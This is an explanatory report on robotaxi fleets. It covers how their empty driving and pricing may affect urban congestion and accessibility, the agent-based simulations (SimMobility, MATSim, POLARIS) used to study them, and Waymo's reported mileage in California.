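# Automated on-demand vehicle fleets in cities: who gains access, and how unregulated deployment can worsen congestion

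## What an automated on-demand fleet is and why its effects are disputed

Automated mobility-on-demand (AMoD) is a transport service in which a fleet of driverless vehicles, called robotaxis, carries passengers on request. Riders book through an app, and after each trip the car goes on to another passenger. For riders, the service is much like ride-hailing, the app-based trips with human drivers that Uber and Lyft sell. The main difference is that a single operator controls all the cars and can send an empty one anywhere at any hour without having to persuade a driver.

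Transport researchers began simulating large AMoD fleets years before any existed, and they still disagree about how such a fleet would affect a city. They largely agree that it could replace a great many private cars, but they dispute how much driving the shared cars would do and who would be better able to get around.

### One car's working day

Fiedler, Čáp and Čertický (2017), in *Impact of Mobility-on-Demand on Traffic Congestion*, simulated a working day in Prague in which a shared fleet served all 981,775 private-car trips. They recorded the purpose of every kilometre driven, which makes their model convenient for tracing what a car does.

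The car waits at one of 40 stations, where it can also be charged and cleaned. When a request comes in, the dispatch software assigns a car from the station nearest the passenger. The car drives empty to the pick-up point, which takes under three minutes on average, carries the passenger to the destination, and then drives empty to the closest station. In the morning people ride from home to work, which would leave too few cars in residential districts and too many around offices. The operator therefore also rebalances the fleet by moving empty cars from areas with too many to areas where it expects requests. In the Prague model, an optimisation program scheduled these transfers for every ten-minute period of the day.

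The average car drove about 256 kilometres that day: 159 with a passenger, 31 on the way to pick-ups, 31 returning to stations and 35 rebalancing. Empty driving, the distance a fleet vehicle covers with no passenger aboard, made up 38% of the total. The station design probably inflates this share somewhat, since a car that can park at the kerb where it drops off its passenger has no return trip. Robotaxis in California spend roughly 58% of their empty time in a parking space, according to Streetsblog NYC.

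### What changes without a driver

A ride-hailing driver usually supplies the car, pays to run it and chooses when to log on. Automation removes the driver's wage, but someone else must then pay for the cars and for charging, cleaning, storing and insuring them. Insurance may get cheaper. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese operator's third-quarter results, puts its insurance premium per car at about 40% of a human-driven taxi's, down from about 50% in 2025. Remote staff also take over some of the driver's work. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that remote staff helped Waymo cars in California 161,824 times in one quarter, or about four times for every hundred rides.

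It is still unclear whether all this makes trips cheaper. According to WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its robotaxis in Guangzhou are now profitable per vehicle. But WeRide as a whole lost 310 million yuan in the third quarter, and Pony AI lost about 914 million, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

Automation also changes when cars are available. The supply of ride-hailing cars at three in the morning depends on how many drivers choose to work then. Robotaxis can run at any hour, stopping only for charging, cleaning and repairs.

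Central control may be the feature of these fleets that matters most for traffic, and it can either reduce or increase driving. A ride-hailing platform can only encourage its drivers to go to busy areas, while a fleet operator can send cars there directly, and good dispatch software reduces the driving required. *Network Impacts of Automated Mobility-on-Demand* (Oh, Lentzakis and colleagues, 2020) cites simulations by Hyland and Mahmassani with Chicago taxi data, in which more sophisticated assignment served more requests with a limited fleet and left fewer cars running empty. But an empty driverless car takes up no driver's time, so an operator has less reason to avoid empty trips. Waymo, the largest American operator, disputes this. Its spokesman Ethan Teicher told Streetsblog NYC that the business depends on cutting empty miles because the company owns its cars.

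### Measuring traffic, and the word "unregulated"

Vehicle-kilometres are the total distance that vehicles drive, with or without passengers. Passenger-kilometres are the total distance that people travel in any vehicle. Occupancy is passenger-kilometres divided by vehicle-kilometres, or the average number of people aboard per kilometre driven. Roads fill up as vehicle-kilometres increase. Passenger-kilometres are closer to what people want from a transport system, though they are still a poor measure of whether people can get where they need to go.

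If a robotaxi drives 3 kilometres empty to fetch Anna and then takes her 10 kilometres, it travels 13 vehicle-kilometres for 10 passenger-kilometres, an occupancy of 0.77. If Anna had driven herself, occupancy would have been 1, so a robotaxi can be emptier on average than a car carrying only its owner. If Ben, who lives along the way, books a separate 8-kilometre ride and a robotaxi drives another 3 kilometres empty to reach him, the two rides total 24 vehicle-kilometres. In a pooled ride, people who booked separately share a vehicle for part of the way. The car might then drive 3 kilometres empty and 11 with Anna aboard, including a 1-kilometre detour, with Ben beside her for 8. This reduces the total to 14 vehicle-kilometres and raises occupancy to about 1.4. Much of the optimism about AMoD depends on passengers agreeing to pool their rides.

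Unregulated deployment means adding an AMoD service with no fleet limit, road charge, service-area rule or duty to support public transport. An operator can hold every vehicle safety permit its government requires and still run an unregulated service in this sense, because the term refers only to rules on traffic, prices and fleets.

### Robotaxi services in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and five times its October fleet a year after that. With openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September it reached 14 cities, by the count of Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo says little about how it divides the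 fleet between them, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passed on estimates by Bloomberg. The eight largest were these:

| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
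| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

That is about three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles and one for every two square kilometres in Phoenix. In California, Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in September, about 50% more than a year earlier, and the average ride over the quarter was 4.25 miles (6.8 kilometres), according to Hubbard.

Other American fleets drive much less than Waymo's. Lambert reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) that Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, but Waymo still drove seven times as far nationwide.

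China has several operators of comparable size. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. Its connected service area in Guangzhou covered over 1,000 square kilometres. WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East, where it serves Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Baidu's Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October, some of them only for tests, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

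These numbers are small compared with a city's total traffic. The Prague simulation needed 51,249 vehicles for one city, about thirteen times as many as Waymo had in the entire United States in October. Nobody has yet observed a fleet as large as the models assume.

Robotaxis are no longer a small part of the taxi market in some US cities. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that robotaxis had taken 15% of rider spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. These figures can overstate the share of rides if robotaxis charge more than the average. In Los Angeles, human drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from the firm Gridwise reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. If Waymo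 is the cause, at least some robotaxi trips have replaced ride-hailing trips, but the data don't show where the rest came from.

Removing the driver has not clearly made rides cheap. A trip with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). Waymo has begun to sell a subscription to its most frequent riders. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) lists priority matching, free cancellations and 10% credits among the benefits, so a subscriber may get a car ahead of someone who pays by the ride. Abroad, Pony AI says it concentrates on markets where fares are high, and WeRide earns over 90% of its robotaxi revenue outside China. Low fares remain possible later, since companies with few cars and large losses have good reason to start with the customers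 who will pay most.

### Two expectations

In the optimistic view, a city with shared automated vehicles needs fewer vehicles and less parking, because a private car stands idle for most of the day and a shared one can serve many people in that time. Fiedler and colleagues suggest a reduction of up to fivefold. If fares fall because there is no driver to pay, people who cannot drive or cannot afford a car could reach jobs and shops that a thin bus network does not serve. Pooled rides would also reduce the total distance driven. Santi and others, cited by Oh and colleagues, used New York taxi data to show that combining trips could shorten this distance considerably.

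Some worry that the same cheap, comfortable rides will attract some people who would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed home. Trips by people who would have stayed home are induced demand, meaning travel that happens only because it has become cheaper or easier. The added car trips, along with driving between passengers, would slow buses as well as cars. Transit agencies would lose riders and fare income, and might cut service. People who can pay for a robotaxi would benefit, at least until traffic slows them too, while those who depend on the bus would have worse service. Oh and colleagues note that ride-hailing had already produced similar effects.

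The Sam Schwartz program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans estimated in a report that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle-miles a day in New York if no existing taxi trips disappeared, according to Streetsblog NYC. Robotaxis that replaced ride-hailing cars would add fewer miles, but they would still add some because they drive further empty for each mile with a passenger. Waymo objected that its cars would never be more than a fraction of those in New York, where more than 100,000 people drive for hire, and that the share of miles its cars drive empty was falling. The first point is fair for now, although a fivefold expansion would weaken it. The second is less convincing because the empty share in California rose to 47.9% of all miles in the third quarter of 2026.

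Much of this dispute comes from whether people count cars or traffic. A city can have far fewer cars and still have more traffic if each remaining car drives enough. The first simulations found both effects, but the reduction in cars became more widely known than the increase in traffic.

### The early replacement studies

Around 2014, several groups studied how many shared driverless cars would be needed to replace private ones. Spieser and others found that a smaller fleet could serve every private-vehicle trip in Singapore with reasonable waiting times. Fagnant and Kockelman (2014) simulated a shared fleet serving a portion of the trips from an American household travel survey in a synthetic city resembling Austin, Texas. According to Oh and colleagues, each shared vehicle in that study replaced nearly twelve private cars, handled 31 to 41 requests a day and made 11 parking spaces unnecessary.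 Fiedler and colleagues report that the twelvefold cut in cars came with a 10.7% rise in total distance, so each shared car drove about thirteen times as far as a private car had.

Robotaxis are not that busy yet. WeRide reports that its cars in China average 21 rides a day, and that the most any one car has completed in a day is 33. Dividing Waymo's September rides in California by Bloomberg's estimates of its San Francisco and Los Angeles fleets gives fewer than 25 rides per car per day. These services are new and may well become busier, so the gap does not refute the 2014 figure, but no operator has yet shown it can reach that figure.

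The more serious problem is that most early studies took one or both of two shortcuts. One was to fix travel times, so that a journey from A to B takes, say, 14 minutes whether ten cars are on the road or ten thousand. The program removes the car from A and puts it back at B 14 minutes later, which modellers call teleporting. In such a model, an extra 10.7% of driving cannot slow anyone down. Fixed travel times also inflate the replacement ratio, because cars stuck in traffic complete fewer rides in a day and the operator needs more of them.

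The other shortcut was to fix the trips. The modellers took a list of journeys that people already make, usually by private car, and assigned some or all of them to the fleet. Nobody in the model switches from a bus to a robotaxi or goes out for an extra dinner because the ride home is easy. This leaves out much of what the pessimists fear, as well as the hoped-for gain. Someone without a car who stays at home today has no trip on the list, so the model can't count the trip to a clinic that a robotaxi would make possible.

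In their model of Prague, Fiedler and colleagues kept the trips fixed and gave every road a speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour, but they counted the cars on each stretch of road and could see where the extra cars would cause congestion. Oh and colleagues went further by modelling all of Singapore, with travellers who choose how to travel and roads that slow as they fill. In their model, the new service added vehicle-kilometres and delay while the flow of passengers hardly changed.

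## How simulations model travellers and fleets and measure accessibility

Oh and colleagues modelled Singapore with SimMobility, an agent-based simulation program from the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology. In an agent-based simulation, each simulated person and vehicle makes its own choices and moves through a shared road network. The program calculates how many bus riders will switch to AMoD and how much traffic will slow from millions of these choices, rather than taking those figures as inputs, so the results are only as good as the rules and data behind the choices.

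*An Overview of Agent-Based Traffic Simulators* (Nguyen, Farrenkopf and colleagues, 2021) describes SimMobility as working on three time scales. The long-term level covers where people live and whether they own a car, the mid-term level covers a day's travel, and the short-term level covers braking and lane changes. The AMoD studies rely mainly on the mid-term level, which takes car ownership as given, so a simulated family can leave its car at home and call a robotaxi but can't sell the car.

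### The people and their day

The program first needs a synthetic population, a list of invented residents whose characteristics add up to the city's known or projected totals. Oh and colleagues used about 6.5 million invented residents for Singapore in 2030, generated by a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how traits such as age and income occur together. Nahmias-Biran, Oke and Kumar (2021), in *Who benefits from AVs?*, instead used prototype cities, each combining the average travel habits of a type of city with one real city's road network. The totals that the residents of these cities have to match include age, gender, employment, household income and car ownership.

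A module called Pre-day then creates a schedule for each resident. It first determines whether the person goes out and for which purposes (work, education, shopping or something else). For each round trip, called a tour, it selects a destination, a way of travelling and the times of departure and arrival. Finally, it adds stops along the way, such as a supermarket between the office and home. At every step, the module calculates the probability of each option and draws one at random according to those probabilities.

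Many older models start from a table of trips between pairs of districts, which doesn't record why people travel or what else they do that day. In a daily schedule, one change can affect the rest, and a cheaper ride can lead to an outing that was not worth the trip before. The program can therefore produce induced demand, which the early replacement studies could not because they used fixed lists of trips.

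### How a traveller chooses

Each option has a utility, a number for how attractive it is to a particular person. One part, V, comes from things the modeller can measure. In the prototype cities these include time spent in the vehicle, waiting and walking, cost, the number of transfers on public transport, and the traveller's age, gender and car ownership. The rest is random and stands for everything the modeller can't see, such as heavy shopping bags or a dislike of buses.

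If the random parts are independent of each other and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing option i has a simple form, the logit formula:

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options. The scale parameter μ sets how strongly the measured part affects the choice. With a large μ, nearly everyone takes the option with the highest V, and with μ near zero, people choose almost at random.

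Suppose Clara travels 8 kilometres to work and can take a bus, her car or an AMoD ride. Let μ be 1, and let each minute lower her utility by 0.05 and each dollar by 0.20, so that she would pay $15 to save an hour. These weights are invented for the example. The fare comes from Nahmias-Biran, Oke and Kumar, whose Baltimore-based prototype city has a taxi fare of $1.80 plus $1.38 per kilometre, or $12.84 for Clara's trip without waiting charges. Let AMoD cost the same as a taxi at first and then $6.42, half the taxi fare, which is the proportion they assume.

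| Option | Minutes, door to door | Cost | V | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 40 | $2.00 | −2.40 | 40.6% | 32.3% |
| Car | 20 | $6.00 | −2.20 | 49.6% | 39.5% |
| AMoD | 25 | $12.84, then $6.42 | −3.82, then −2.53 | 9.8% | 28.2% |

For AMoD at the full fare, V = −0.05 × 25 − 0.20 × 12.84 = −3.82. The exponential of V is 0.022 for AMoD, 0.091 for the bus and 0.111 for the car. Dividing 0.022 by the sum of all three gives a 9.8% probability of choosing AMoD. If the fare were halved, about 282 of a thousand residents exactly like Clara would take AMoD, up from 98.

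In this simple formula, AMoD draws riders from the bus and the car in proportion to their earlier shares, because the ratio between those two shares depends only on the utilities of the bus and the car. This is often wrong, because a cheap robotaxi resembles a taxi more than a bicycle and should attract a larger share of taxi customers than of cyclists. SimMobility therefore also uses nested logit models, which group similar options so that they compete more closely with each other. How the modeller groups the options affects how many AMoD riders come from buses in the results.

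### The fleet, the roads and the repeated runs

When the simulated clock reaches the time of an AMoD trip, the traveller sends a request to the fleet controller, the part of the program that represents the operator. *From Traditional to Automated Mobility on Demand* (Nahmias-Biran, Oke and colleagues, 2019) describes this process in detail. The request contains the pick-up and drop-off points, whether the traveller will share, the longest acceptable wait and the longest acceptable delay on arrival. Every ten seconds the controller revises the cars' schedules, which are lists of instructions to pick up, drop off, cruise to a district or park. It assigns pooled rides first, trying to fit each new passenger into a car with free seats. If the detour would break the time limit of anyone already in that car's schedule, it tries another car. It then assigns the closest empty vehicles to people who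 want to ride alone.

The program can also simulate human taxi drivers, who are much harder to model. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues used a month of GPS records from a large Singapore fleet to estimate when drivers take a break, which district they cruise in and whether they wait at a taxi stand. About 30% chose a stand over cruising.

Modellers also have to choose the number of robotaxis. Oh and colleagues looked for a fleet size that would serve every request with a wait of under six minutes while leaving few cars idle at the peak. It ranged from 27,000 vehicles at their highest fare to 43,000 at their lowest. A profit-seeking company might run fewer cars and let people wait longer or turn them away, and both service and traffic would then differ from the simulation.

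The cars then have to share the roads. SimMobility's mid-term traffic model is mesoscopic, meaning that it follows every vehicle but doesn't simulate how each one steers and brakes. It sets the speed on a stretch of road from the density of vehicles there and adds queues where they build up. Studies of fleet control often use a shortcut. Li, Alharbi and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, name a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads as the most common way to represent congestion in that field:

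travel time = empty-road time × (1 + 0.15 × (flow / capacity)⁴)

A drive that takes 10 minutes on an empty road takes 11.5 minutes when traffic flow equals the road's capacity and 17.6 minutes when flow is 50% above capacity. Because delay grows with the fourth power of flow, a few hundred extra robotaxis add very little delay on a quiet road but a lot on one that is already full.

The result is a mismatch, because residents picked their routes and modes using expected travel times, and the simulated roads may turn out slower. The program corrects the expectation and runs again:

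new expected time = w × old expected time + (1 − w) × simulated time

If Clara expected a 20-minute drive and it took 30, a w of 0.5 makes her expect 25 minutes next time. The runs continue until the expected times stop changing much. Oh and colleagues use one such loop to settle route choices and another to send new travel and waiting times back to Pre-day, where residents can also change their mode, their destination or whether they travel at all.

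Models of travel demand and traffic can be hard to bring into agreement. Agriesti, Roncoli and Nahmias-Biran (2024), in *An equilibrium-seeking search algorithm*, linked a SimMobility model of Tallinn's residents to a separate traffic model and at first fed the output of each directly into the other. Morning car trips rose from 92,487 to 135,103, fell to 98,320 and rose again to 133,274. Whenever the roads looked clear, too many residents drove, and the resulting congestion discouraged them from driving in the next round. Restarting from travel times between the two extremes reduced the swings, but in the last runs, which used a more detailed traffic model, car trips still alternated between roughly 102,000 and 114,000. A swing of that size could hide a modest effect of AMoD, so anyone comparing a city with and without the service needs to know how closely each run had converged.

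It is hard to find out how closely SimMobility's travel-demand and traffic parts agreed in the final run. Agriesti and colleagues know of no publication that explains how the two parts converge or analyses the resulting equilibrium. Oh and colleagues give the averaging formula, but the formula alone can't show how close the agreement was. Nahmias-Biran, one of Agriesti's colleagues on the paper, also led several SimMobility studies of AMoD, so the criticism comes partly from a researcher who has worked with the model.

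Agriesti and colleagues add that a model can converge fully and still be wrong. If simulated residents react too weakly to delay, the runs will converge on a state in which too many people drive.

### How MATSim and POLARIS differ

MATSim, which began at ETH Zurich, settles on agents' daily plans by trial and error. Each agent has several plans for the day, carries one out and scores it. Agents are more likely to choose high-scoring plans next time, while the program alters other plans by changing a route, departure time or mode. Nguyen and colleagues call this process co-evolutionary because each agent's best plan depends on what all the others do. The simulation stops when the scores level off. SimMobility, by contrast, draws each schedule from choice models that researchers have fitted to survey data. Agriesti and colleagues find MATSim's treatment of individual behaviour less detailed,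 and they think its reliance on historical data makes it poorly suited to futures in which travel habits change, including those with automated driving.

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed POLARIS to combine in one framework tasks that otherwise need several separate programs. Each simulated traveller has components for planning activities, choosing routes and moving about, and can reschedule activities.

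For AMoD, the details of booking may matter more than these differences in design. A real rider sees a fare and a waiting time in an app and can refuse. Engelhardt, Dandl and colleagues (2022), in *FleetPy*, compared the main open-source programs and found that in MATSim and POLARIS travellers just book, while in SimMobility they can also send a request that the operator accepts or rejects. FleetPy, their own program, adds an offer that the traveller can decline. SimMobility partly makes up for lacking this step by repeating its runs, so that long waits on one simulated day make AMoD less attractive on the next, but it can't represent a traveller who sees a 14-minute wait in the app and takes the bus instead.

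### From choices to accessibility

Accessibility means how easily a person can reach jobs, shops, schools and other activities, given time, money and available transport. The simplest way to measure it is to count the places within a set limit, such as the jobs within 45 minutes of someone's home. Anyone can check such a count, and it requires no theory of what people want. Its weakness is that it only registers changes in journey time that cross the limit. If a bus journey slows from 44 minutes to 46, every job at the end of it drops out of the count, but speeding it up from 44 minutes to 20 doesn't affect the count.

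Distance-weighted measures avoid the sharp limit by giving each job a weight that falls as travel time increases, for example exp(−0.05 × minutes). A job 20 minutes away counts as 0.37 of a job, and one 40 minutes away as 0.14. Both kinds of measure usually treat all residents of a district alike, whatever their income or age. If they use only travel time, they also leave out fares, so Clara's cheaper ride to work would not change either figure because it takes as long as before.

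The logit model offers a measure that does include fares. It is the expected utility of the best option open to a person, and for the logit formula it equals, apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons:

A = (1/μ) ln Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

Economists call this the logsum. For Clara, the three exponentials add up to 0.223 before the fare cut and 0.281 after it, so her logsum rises from −1.50 to −1.27. Both logsums are higher than the V of her best single option, the car at −2.20, because she benefits from having the bus and the robotaxi available on days when the unmeasured part makes one of them the better choice.

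The logarithm of the distance-weighted job count is a special case of the logsum. The two are equal when the options are destinations and V is the logarithm of the number of jobs in each one minus 0.05 per minute of travel. The full model also includes prices, other activities, differences between people and a choice of modes.

SimMobility passes logsums up its hierarchy of choices. The logsum over modes and destinations enters the choice of how many tours to make, and that choice feeds the decision whether to go out at all. The value at the top covers every daily schedule open to the person, including combinations such as a stop at the shops on the way home. In this form it has no unit, so Nahmias-Biran, Oke and Kumar convert it into what they call activity-based accessibility (ABA), a person's expected benefit from the best daily schedule open to them, in minutes or money:

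ABA = (A − A₀) / (size of the change in A when every trip takes one minute longer or costs one dollar more)

A₀ is the person's logsum when walking is the only way to travel. The numerator is therefore the gain from the transport system over walking alone, and the denominator is what one minute or one dollar is worth to that person. In the printed formula, the denominator is A with the extra minute minus A without it, which is negative, so the example here uses its absolute value.

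Walking 8 kilometres would take Clara about 96 minutes, which gives a utility of −4.80. This is also her walk-only logsum, since walking is the only option it includes. The example leaves walking out of her ordinary options because few people would walk that far to work. Before the fare cut, her logsum is −1.50, which is 3.30 higher than the walk-only logsum. An extra minute on every option lowers the logsum by 0.05, so her accessibility is 3.30 / 0.05, or 66.0 minutes. With the cheaper fare it is 70.6 minutes. An extra dollar on every option lowers the logsum by 0.20, so her accessibility in money rises from $16.51 to $17.65. The fare cut is worth 4.6 minutes or $1.14 per trip to her, much less than the $6.42 taken off the fare, because she usually travels some other way.

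The same arithmetic shows how AMoD could leave Clara worse off. If everything else stays the same, a new or cheaper option can only raise the logsum. But if the extra robotaxis slow the bus, the car and the AMoD ride by more than 4.6 minutes each, she loses more from the traffic than she gained from the fare. Someone who would never take a robotaxi is worse off with any delay. Unless other services are cut or become more expensive, a new service can reduce accessibility in these models only by slowing travel, so simulations with fixed travel times always give a favourable result.

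The conversion is less simple for a whole day than for one trip. People can also stay at home, and an extra minute per trip doesn't make that option worse, so the denominator differs from person to person.

Studies also use different benchmarks. An earlier paper by Nahmias-Biran, Oke and colleagues, *Evaluating the impacts of shared automated mobility on-demand services* (2020), modelled a small virtual city with 351,000 residents and compared each person's logsum with what it would be if travel took no time and cost nothing. That measures the distance from an ideal, while the walk-only benchmark measures the gain over a minimum, so the two sets of values are not comparable, even for the same city.

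### Minutes, dollars and income

Converting utility into dollars creates a problem when a study compares rich and poor people, because a dollar matters more to a poorer person. Suppose David makes the same 8-kilometre trip as Clara, with the same three options. Travel time affects his utility as much as it affects hers, but he earns less, and each dollar he spends lowers his utility by 0.40, twice the drop for Clara.

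When the AMoD fare halves, the probability that David takes it rises from 2% to 19%. His logsum rises by 0.19 and Clara's by 0.23, which is equivalent to 3.8 minutes for him and 4.6 for her, or $0.48 and $1.14. His benefit is about five-sixths of hers in minutes but well under half in dollars, although the trip is the same. A city that compared two policies by adding up all residents' dollar gains would count Clara's gain as more than twice David's, even though the two are similar in minutes.

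Nahmias-Biran and colleagues also point out that poor people in their virtual city are willing to pay little for additional travel because housing, food, clothes and medical care take so much of their income. A cheap AMoD service might therefore reduce inequality more than calculations based on willingness to pay suggest.

Minutes are the fairer unit here, but using them also means assuming that a minute matters equally to everybody. A minute may matter more to a parent with two jobs than to a retired person with a free afternoon.

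The choice of unit can even change which groups appear to gain. In one scenario for the virtual city, AMoD replaced all taxis and ride-hailing. Residents earning S$4,000 to S$4,999 a month lost 0.9 minutes of accessibility at the median but gained S$0.60. Those earning up to S$1,000 gained 25 minutes, but only S$1.30. Both measures start from the same logsum, and a fixed conversion rate could not turn a loss into a gain. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaling step. The value of a minute or a dollar to a person depends on the available options, so it can change when the options change.

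The virtual city's accessibility values also had such long tails that the researchers trimmed a quarter of them from each end before plotting or averaging. Such extremes can arise when someone hardly travels. An extra dollar per trip then barely lowers the person's logsum, and dividing by that small change makes the converted value enormous. Using a median or trimmed average is sensible, but it obscures the people with extreme values, some of whom may have the worst access.

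### Where the models are weak

The least certain input is how much people will like riding in a driverless car. Oh and colleagues drew on a stated-preference survey, which asks people to choose among described options. Seshadri, Kumarga and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding preferences for Automated Mobility on Demand using a smartphone-based stated preference*, collected 2,500 answers from 350 people in Singapore through a phone app that could also record how they actually travelled. They found clear differences between demographic groups and stress that people tend to stay with the mode they already use. The work is careful, but 350 people who had almost certainly never used such a service are a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of 6.5 million.

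Other studies had no survey of this kind. For the virtual city, Nahmias-Biran and colleagues assumed that people feel about AMoD much as they do about ride-hailing. The 2012 Singapore travel survey behind the model had no suitable data on ride-hailing either, so they assumed that people feel about ride-hailing much as they do about taxis. Simulated residents therefore choose robotaxis as they would choose taxis with different prices and waiting times. The model does not account for riders who enjoy the privacy of an empty car or fear being alone in it. Robotaxis now carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week in California alone, so researchers with access to trip data could estimate these preferences from real choices.

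Fares are the second large assumption, and they vary widely between studies. Oh and colleagues tested AMoD fares of 75%, 100% and 125% of the taxi fare. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues assumed half the taxi fare in 2019 and 2021. For the virtual city in 2020, they set the ride-hailing fare 28% below the taxi fare and the AMoD fare at a third of the ride-hailing fare, or about 24% of the taxi fare. An 8-kilometre, 15-minute taxi ride costs S$11.95 under the formula in Oh and colleagues, so the same trip by AMoD would cost from about S$2.85 to S$14.95 across these studies.

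The choice of fare within that range can decide a study's outcome. Nahmias-Biran and colleagues report a MATSim study of Austin, Texas, in which Liu and others varied only the fare. Shared automated vehicles accounted for 50.9% of all trips in the region at 50 cents a mile and 12.9% at 75 cents. The steep drop may partly reflect how the modellers represented costs, but it shows that results based on a single fare deserve little confidence. The low fares in these studies depend on mature technology, cheap equipment and supportive regulation.

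Modellers usually defend their simulations by showing that they reproduce current travel. In Tallinn, the simulated shares of trips by car, public transport and foot came within one percentage point of the observed ones. A good fit is necessary, but it tests the model only on travel options that already exist. *A simulation-based evaluation of a Cargo-Hitching service for E-commerce using mobility-on-demand vehicles* (2020) uses the same Singapore model to study parcel delivery, and its demand model for 2030 relies on one calibrated to travel in 2012. Working hours, online shopping and working from home may all have changed by 2030.

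When a study compares two runs of the same model, errors that affect both runs, such as a wrong count of schools or an outdated bus timetable, largely cancel out. Errors in the assumed tastes and fares for AMoD do not, because those assumptions appear in only one of the runs. The most reassuring design is to repeat the comparison over a range of such assumptions, as Oh and colleagues did with fares, and see which results hold.

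Other researchers also have trouble checking the work. Li and colleagues reviewed research on fleet control, the algorithms that match cars to riders and move empty cars around. Authors often describe their simulators poorly or keep them private, many use data that nobody else can obtain, and some simplify the road network to save computing time without mentioning it. They also often don't properly report the fleet size, which directly affects waiting times and how much the cars are used. Most of these studies hold travel times fixed whatever the fleet does, and most assume that a robotaxi can always find somewhere to park.

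Fixed travel times are reasonable for a fleet that makes up a tiny part of traffic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but not for one that replaces a city's private cars. The SimMobility studies simulate congestion, but they depend more on their assumptions about behaviour. They are also hard for outsiders to repeat, because each run involves millions of agents and many choice models and so requires a lot of data and effort.

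## Empty driving between passengers

The traffic a robotaxi adds depends on how far it drives empty and how many people it carries the rest of the time. One formula combines both and can be used to compare robotaxis with private cars, and real fleets with simulated ones.

Suppose a fleet drives V kilometres in a day, a share e of them with nobody aboard. It then drives V(1 − e) kilometres with passengers. If it carries o people on average over those kilometres, it produces P = o × V(1 − e) passenger-kilometres. The distance driven for each kilometre that a person travels is therefore:

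V / P = 1 / (o(1 − e))

In Anna's unshared ride, the car drove 3 of its 13 kilometres empty and carried one person for the rest, so e is 0.23, o is 1 and V/P is 1.3. Each additional percentage point of empty driving adds more distance than the last. Raising the empty share from 10% to 20% adds 12.5% to the distance driven, and raising it from 40% to 50% adds 20%.

A private car always has its driver aboard, so e is zero and V/P can't exceed 1. V/P is 1 for people who drive alone and 0.67 if cars carry 1.5 people on average. A fleet's V/P is no higher than a lone driver's only if its empty share is at most 1 − 1/o, which is 29% when o is 1.4.

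The comparison somewhat favours private cars. A father who drives his daughter 5 kilometres to school and returns alone adds 10 vehicle-kilometres and 15 passenger-kilometres to the statistics, although only the daughter needed to go anywhere. If a robotaxi took her, the return trip would count as empty driving.

### Waymo's miles in California

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage every quarter. Companies can claim confidentiality for parts of the files, and CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* shows that Waymo has often done so. The monthly totals are public, however, and separate the miles driven while waiting or repositioning, on the way to a confirmed pick-up, and with a passenger.

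From the start of full commercial service in August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger (Abdelhalim, 2026, *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*). The service grew by about 15% a month, which should have made it more efficient, since a bigger fleet is more likely to have a car near the next customer.

The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from only 36% in the first month to 55–57% by mid-2025 and has stayed there since. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. The average car's wait between rides also fell, to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period. Abdelhalim found that the share of miles spent driving to pick-ups declined slowly and steadily, while the share spent waiting and repositioning fluctuated without a trend.

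The monthly figures help explain the plateau. According to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the regulator's files, the average Waymo ride in July 2025 involved 3.5 miles with a passenger and 2.7 without. In December the figures were 3.8 and 2.9. Rides had become longer, which Abdelhalim attributes to new suburban areas and freeway service, but the empty distance had grown by nearly the same proportion.

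Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, sees success in the same kind of data because the share of empty driving fell from about 63% to 44%. He argues that researchers should rely less on hypothetical scenarios and more on operating data. The improvement is real, but much of it comes from starting the count when the service was new and had few customers.

In more recent data, the share of miles driven with a passenger reached 58.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the highest so far, leaving 41.1% empty. For the third quarter, Hubbard puts the empty share at 47.9%. With an average ride of 4.25 miles, that would mean about 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from 2.7 a quarter earlier. So large a change in three months could reflect a real shift in operations, such as the fleet growing faster than ridership, or a difference in what the two compilations count.

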